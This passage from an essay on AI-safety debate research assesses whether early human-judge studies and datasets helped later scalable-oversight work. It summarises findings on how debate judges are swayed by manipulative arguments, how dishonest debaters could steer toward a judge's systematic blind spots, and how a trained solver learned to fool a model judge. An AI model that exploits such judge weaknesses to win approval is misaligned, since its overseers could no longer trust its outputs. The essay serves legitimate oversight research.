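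Cotra gave later weeks extra weight because very powerful AI might arrive soon, leaving little time to build things then. But she also thought this kind of work could absorb a constant share, perhaps 1% or 5%, of all machine-learning activity. If so, and the field grows quickly, researcher time will be much more plentiful later, and saving a week of it will matter less. However, a larger field also has more teams that could use the tool. Her argument for extra weight is strongest for work that extra people can't speed up, because that work is limited by calendar time.

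### Did reuse save anyone much time?

QuALITY has the best record of reuse, with at least ten debate studies, but nobody published an estimate of the time it saved. The financial saving was modest. At $9.10 per published question, the 400 questions that Khan and colleagues gave to model judges would have cost about $3,600, or roughly $7,300 if they had written twice as many and discarded the easier half. By comparison, they paid their human judges more than $35,000. The larger benefit was probably that QuALITY spared later teams the work of hiring writers and running two rounds of validation. Teams that used the same questions could also compare their results, a benefit the formula leaves out.

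QuALITY probably left later oversight research much better off, partly because it took almost no resources from the field. The New York University group built it to test reading and would have done so anyway. QuALITY is therefore weak evidence for building oversight tools on purpose, even though it gave the best return in this record.

The judging websites carried over least. Khan and colleagues built their own, so they saved no time on that step. They finished their human experiments in about three months, while Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year. But Khan and colleagues also used models as debaters and hired judges through a commercial platform, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from having read the earlier study.

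Two human-judge studies from October 2026 provide a more recent check. Carro and colleagues wrote their own items and ran the experiment on LimeSurvey, an ordinary survey tool. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated new debates and recruited 400 people through Prolific, which researchers were already using in 2018. They paid each participant $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, or at most $2,000 in total. That is about $5 per verdict, roughly what Khan and colleagues paid, but Liu and colleagues' judges needed only a practice round with feedback instead of two weeks of training.

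Neither study needed an oversight platform or a standing pool of judges. Carro and colleagues did copy some procedures from earlier debate studies. They had both debaters write at the same time, showed each debate in both orders, and used consultancy as the comparison. Copying these choices took almost no effort and probably spared them some pilot studies.

### What would have come anyway

Cotra estimated that without Paul Christiano, a study of human feedback as good as the 2020 summarization project might have come about a year later. Commercial demand then supplied most of the rater operations she had hoped for. If the early work gave researchers a year's lead in managing raters, only projects that ran during that year or soon after benefited.

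The estimate is hard to use because the commercial demand depended partly on the early work. ChatGPT's training method descended from the summarizer's, so if the summarizer had come a year later, companies might also have started spending heavily on raters later. This can't be tested, and Cotra offered the figure only as reasonably likely.

Another of Cotra's replies weakens the infrastructure argument. Critics worried that making models more useful would draw investment into AI and speed up its development. She answered partly that researchers motivated by safety would displace some people who would have done similar work for profit. But the more people they displace, the less new infrastructure the early work adds. Cotra could still say, as she did elsewhere in the post, that it matters who gains the experience.

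Substitutes for the question sets also appeared. Liu and colleagues took their stories from True Detective, a set of puzzles published in 2023 to test models' reasoning. As with QuALITY's stories, debaters could read these texts and judges had not seen them. A team that needed hidden texts in 2024 could have adapted this set, though with more work. In 2022 the team would have had fewer choices, because True Detective came out between one and two years after QuALITY.

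Commercial firms had much less reason to produce records of people being deceived. The debates and verdicts that Michael and colleagues released included arguments by skilled people defending answers they knew were wrong, with the judge's confidence after every round. Arnesen, Rein and Michael needed these records and those of Khan and colleagues to train their judge. Such records are probably the best example of early material that later researchers used and couldn't have bought, although only a few studies used them.

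### Were the failures of 2022 useful?

Parrish and colleagues' two null results might have saved later teams from a dead end, or they might only show that the experiments came too early. People wrote the arguments that the judges read, so weak models, the usual reason given for thinking the experiments came too early, can't explain the failures. The results were about the procedure and the judges.

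The 2022 results led to a better design. In 2023, Bowman's group at New York University hid the story from the judge and allowed more rounds. But the 2022 results were a poor guide to which change mattered. The group's second 2022 study added rebuttals, which later evidence suggests made little difference. A group could have skipped that study and gone straight to hiding the text with little loss.

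The group that did the early work also got most of the saving. Other teams copied the hidden-passage design because it worked, and they would not have needed to know that timed reading had failed first.

The criticism that the work was premature applies better to the AI half of the 2023 study. It found no advantage for debate with GPT-4, but three months later Khan and colleagues found one using GPT-4-Turbo debaters that submitted the best of 16 drafts. The earlier result applied only to one model and one set of prompts.

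### The case for waiting

Cotra saw this risk in 2021, when she wrote that models might not yet be strong enough to engage in debates or to help human evaluators much, and that this could change within a couple of years. She suggested that researchers do more projects like the summarizer in the meantime and stay "on the lookout for opportunities" to go further.

A team that waited until 2024 would have had debaters that could argue competently and model judges that made a pilot cheap. By 2026 it could have skipped human judges altogether, as Google DeepMind did in its debate-training study. Some of what early teams spent weeks teaching judges now fits into a prompt. Kenton and colleagues told their model judge to ignore persuasive language. They also told it to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the solver might cite results that did not exist.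 Those instructions took minutes to apply, but without a critic they did not stop the solver from learning to fool the judge.

Theoretical work needed no experiments, and so no judges of any kind. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) covers debates in which the two sides break a complex problem into simpler ones. It uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to study when such a debate can guarantee correct judgments.

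On this view, the most efficient plan in 2021 would have been to write down the ideas, wait for the models, and then do in months what actually took years.

### Why some things could not wait

Designs take time to find, and each attempt depends on the one before it. Hiring more people doesn't help much when the next pilot can't begin until someone understands why the last one failed. OpenAI discovered obfuscated arguments in 2019 through repeated rounds of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical answer six years later, and the problem was still open in 2026. Theorists could work on it without human judges, but they first had to know that it existed.

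The hidden-passage design is a smaller example. Researchers needed from the first failure in April 2022 until the November 2023 study to develop a version supported by evidence. When stronger models came out, Khan and colleagues could use the design immediately. If nobody had started until 2024, researchers would have had the models before they had a working experiment.

The same argument applies to judges' biases. Irving and Askell suggested in a 2019 essay that researchers test debate judges for particular biases. The 2023 group didn't do it, but Liu and colleagues, who cite the essay, ran such a test seven years after it was published.

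The researchers chose four detective stories with known solutions. In each, two models argued before a judge who had not read the story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then rebutted the other. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a human weakness. Some versions added length or technical-sounding jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some exploited anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one hears first. After exclusions, 369 people remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

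The manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

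The result is less damaging to debate than the title suggests, for two reasons. The researchers selected manipulations for their effect, keeping a manipulated version only if it had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not point out the fallacy or padding that had replaced it. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can point out such flaws.

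Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong, so the truth had little influence on the verdict. But they used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each, with the truthful side first in two and second in the other two, so the difference in accuracy could come from the stories themselves.

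Earlier teams controlled for speaking order by having debaters write simultaneously. Liu and colleagues read those studies but had their debaters take turns, so they can't say how much of the effect would remain under the older procedure. Published methods help only the teams that adopt them. Researchers could also have run the experiment with human writers soon after 2019, which supports the view that some questions about judges went unstudied because no one had asked them, not because they required better models.

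The early studies of people help less with the faults of model judges, such as the following one, which nobody could have learned about from a student debate team in 2023. In one case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, two debaters correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that did not exist. It predicted that one line would write to the wrong end of a list, though the line above prevented this, and it gave two contradictory accounts of what the program would print. The researchers suspected their own prompt, which told the judge to construct a counterexample, and reran the experiment with a simpler prompt.

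### What researchers wanted to know about judges in 2026

Most experiments had stopped using human judges, but the UK AI Security Institute was asking for more research on them. In 2026, its cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris published a call for solutions to "judge hacking" with Witte and Akata. According to Carro and colleagues, the three showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

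Carro and colleagues studied recursive debate, in which the debaters split a large claim into smaller ones and the judge rules on only some of these. The judge's average accuracy is a poor guide in this setting. For example, if a judge is right about 95% of small claims but always wrong about one particular kind that makes up the other 5%, a dishonest debater who can steer the argument toward that kind of claim will win every time. The relevant measure is the judge's worst performance on any claim that a debater can reach, which they acknowledge their experiment did not measure.

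They did test some of the jury designs. Discussion among human judges after a debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When two language models joined the discussion, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Confidence was a useful signal, since judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample.

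In *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argued more broadly that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, yet researchers have barely examined the psychological properties of those judgments. They listed five bottlenecks: biased judgment, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. In a conference workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues pointed out that psychologists had studied heuristics and biases for decades, but that researchers had rarely applied this work to the open-ended text that people rate when they train AI models.

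Seven years after Irving and Askell's essay, and after several studies with human judges, cognitive scientists still considered the field almost empty. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the early work produced knowledge about judges. Their assessment also suggests that much of what researchers need already exists in psychology and did not depend on early oversight work.

### One judge for each part of the problem

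*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) raises a harder problem. Irving, who proposed debate in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-wrote it with three colleagues at the UK institute. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. It warns that the result could look convincing and be wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

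Much of this research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An agent trained on human approval would then mostly make mistakes that people miss. Debate and similar procedures divide a hard task into parts and, according to Bowkis and colleagues, assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They doubt this holds for questions such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to predicting whether the next model will pursue hidden goals. Experts may disagree about that, and a misjudgment could invalidate everything built on it.

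Combining the parts is difficult too. If ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe, but all rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results. Existing procedures have no good way to account for this.

Bowkis and colleagues think that better judge selection, training and interfaces would help but would probably not be enough, because human judgment is limited. These improvements are close to the items on Cotra's 2021 list. She claimed only that such details would affect how well an approach worked, so the two positions are compatible. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right, even a perfect copy of the early rater operations would not solve the main difficulty.

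### How much the early know-how helps

Some of the early work fits the new questions. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to use tasks that an expert finds easy to supervise and a non-expert finds hard, then test which procedures help the non-expert. This is the same design as sandwiching. They also suggest trying different kinds of human support on these tasks, and the early studies offer a starting list of methods, such as pooling verdicts and asking a consultant for evidence against the opposing answer.

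When Khan and colleagues pooled judges' verdicts after debates, 2% to 5% of questions were still marked wrong, either because most judges made the same mistake or because the answer key was wrong. A jury would not correct mistakes that most judges share, and a debater looking for weak points would target them. The early data could therefore help researchers find examples of such mistakes, but there are only a handful, all about short stories.

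The question sets fit much less well because QuALITY and FindTheFlaws both threw out items that their readers or experts found unclear, to remove disagreement. This made sense for scoring a judge, but it left out the kind of question that Bowkis and colleagues consider most important.

Michael and colleagues recorded some of that disagreement by accident, when their debaters called some of QuALITY's official answers arguable. Someone studying questions that divide informed people would want to start with those cases, and would need several experts' opinions on each instead of a single answer key.
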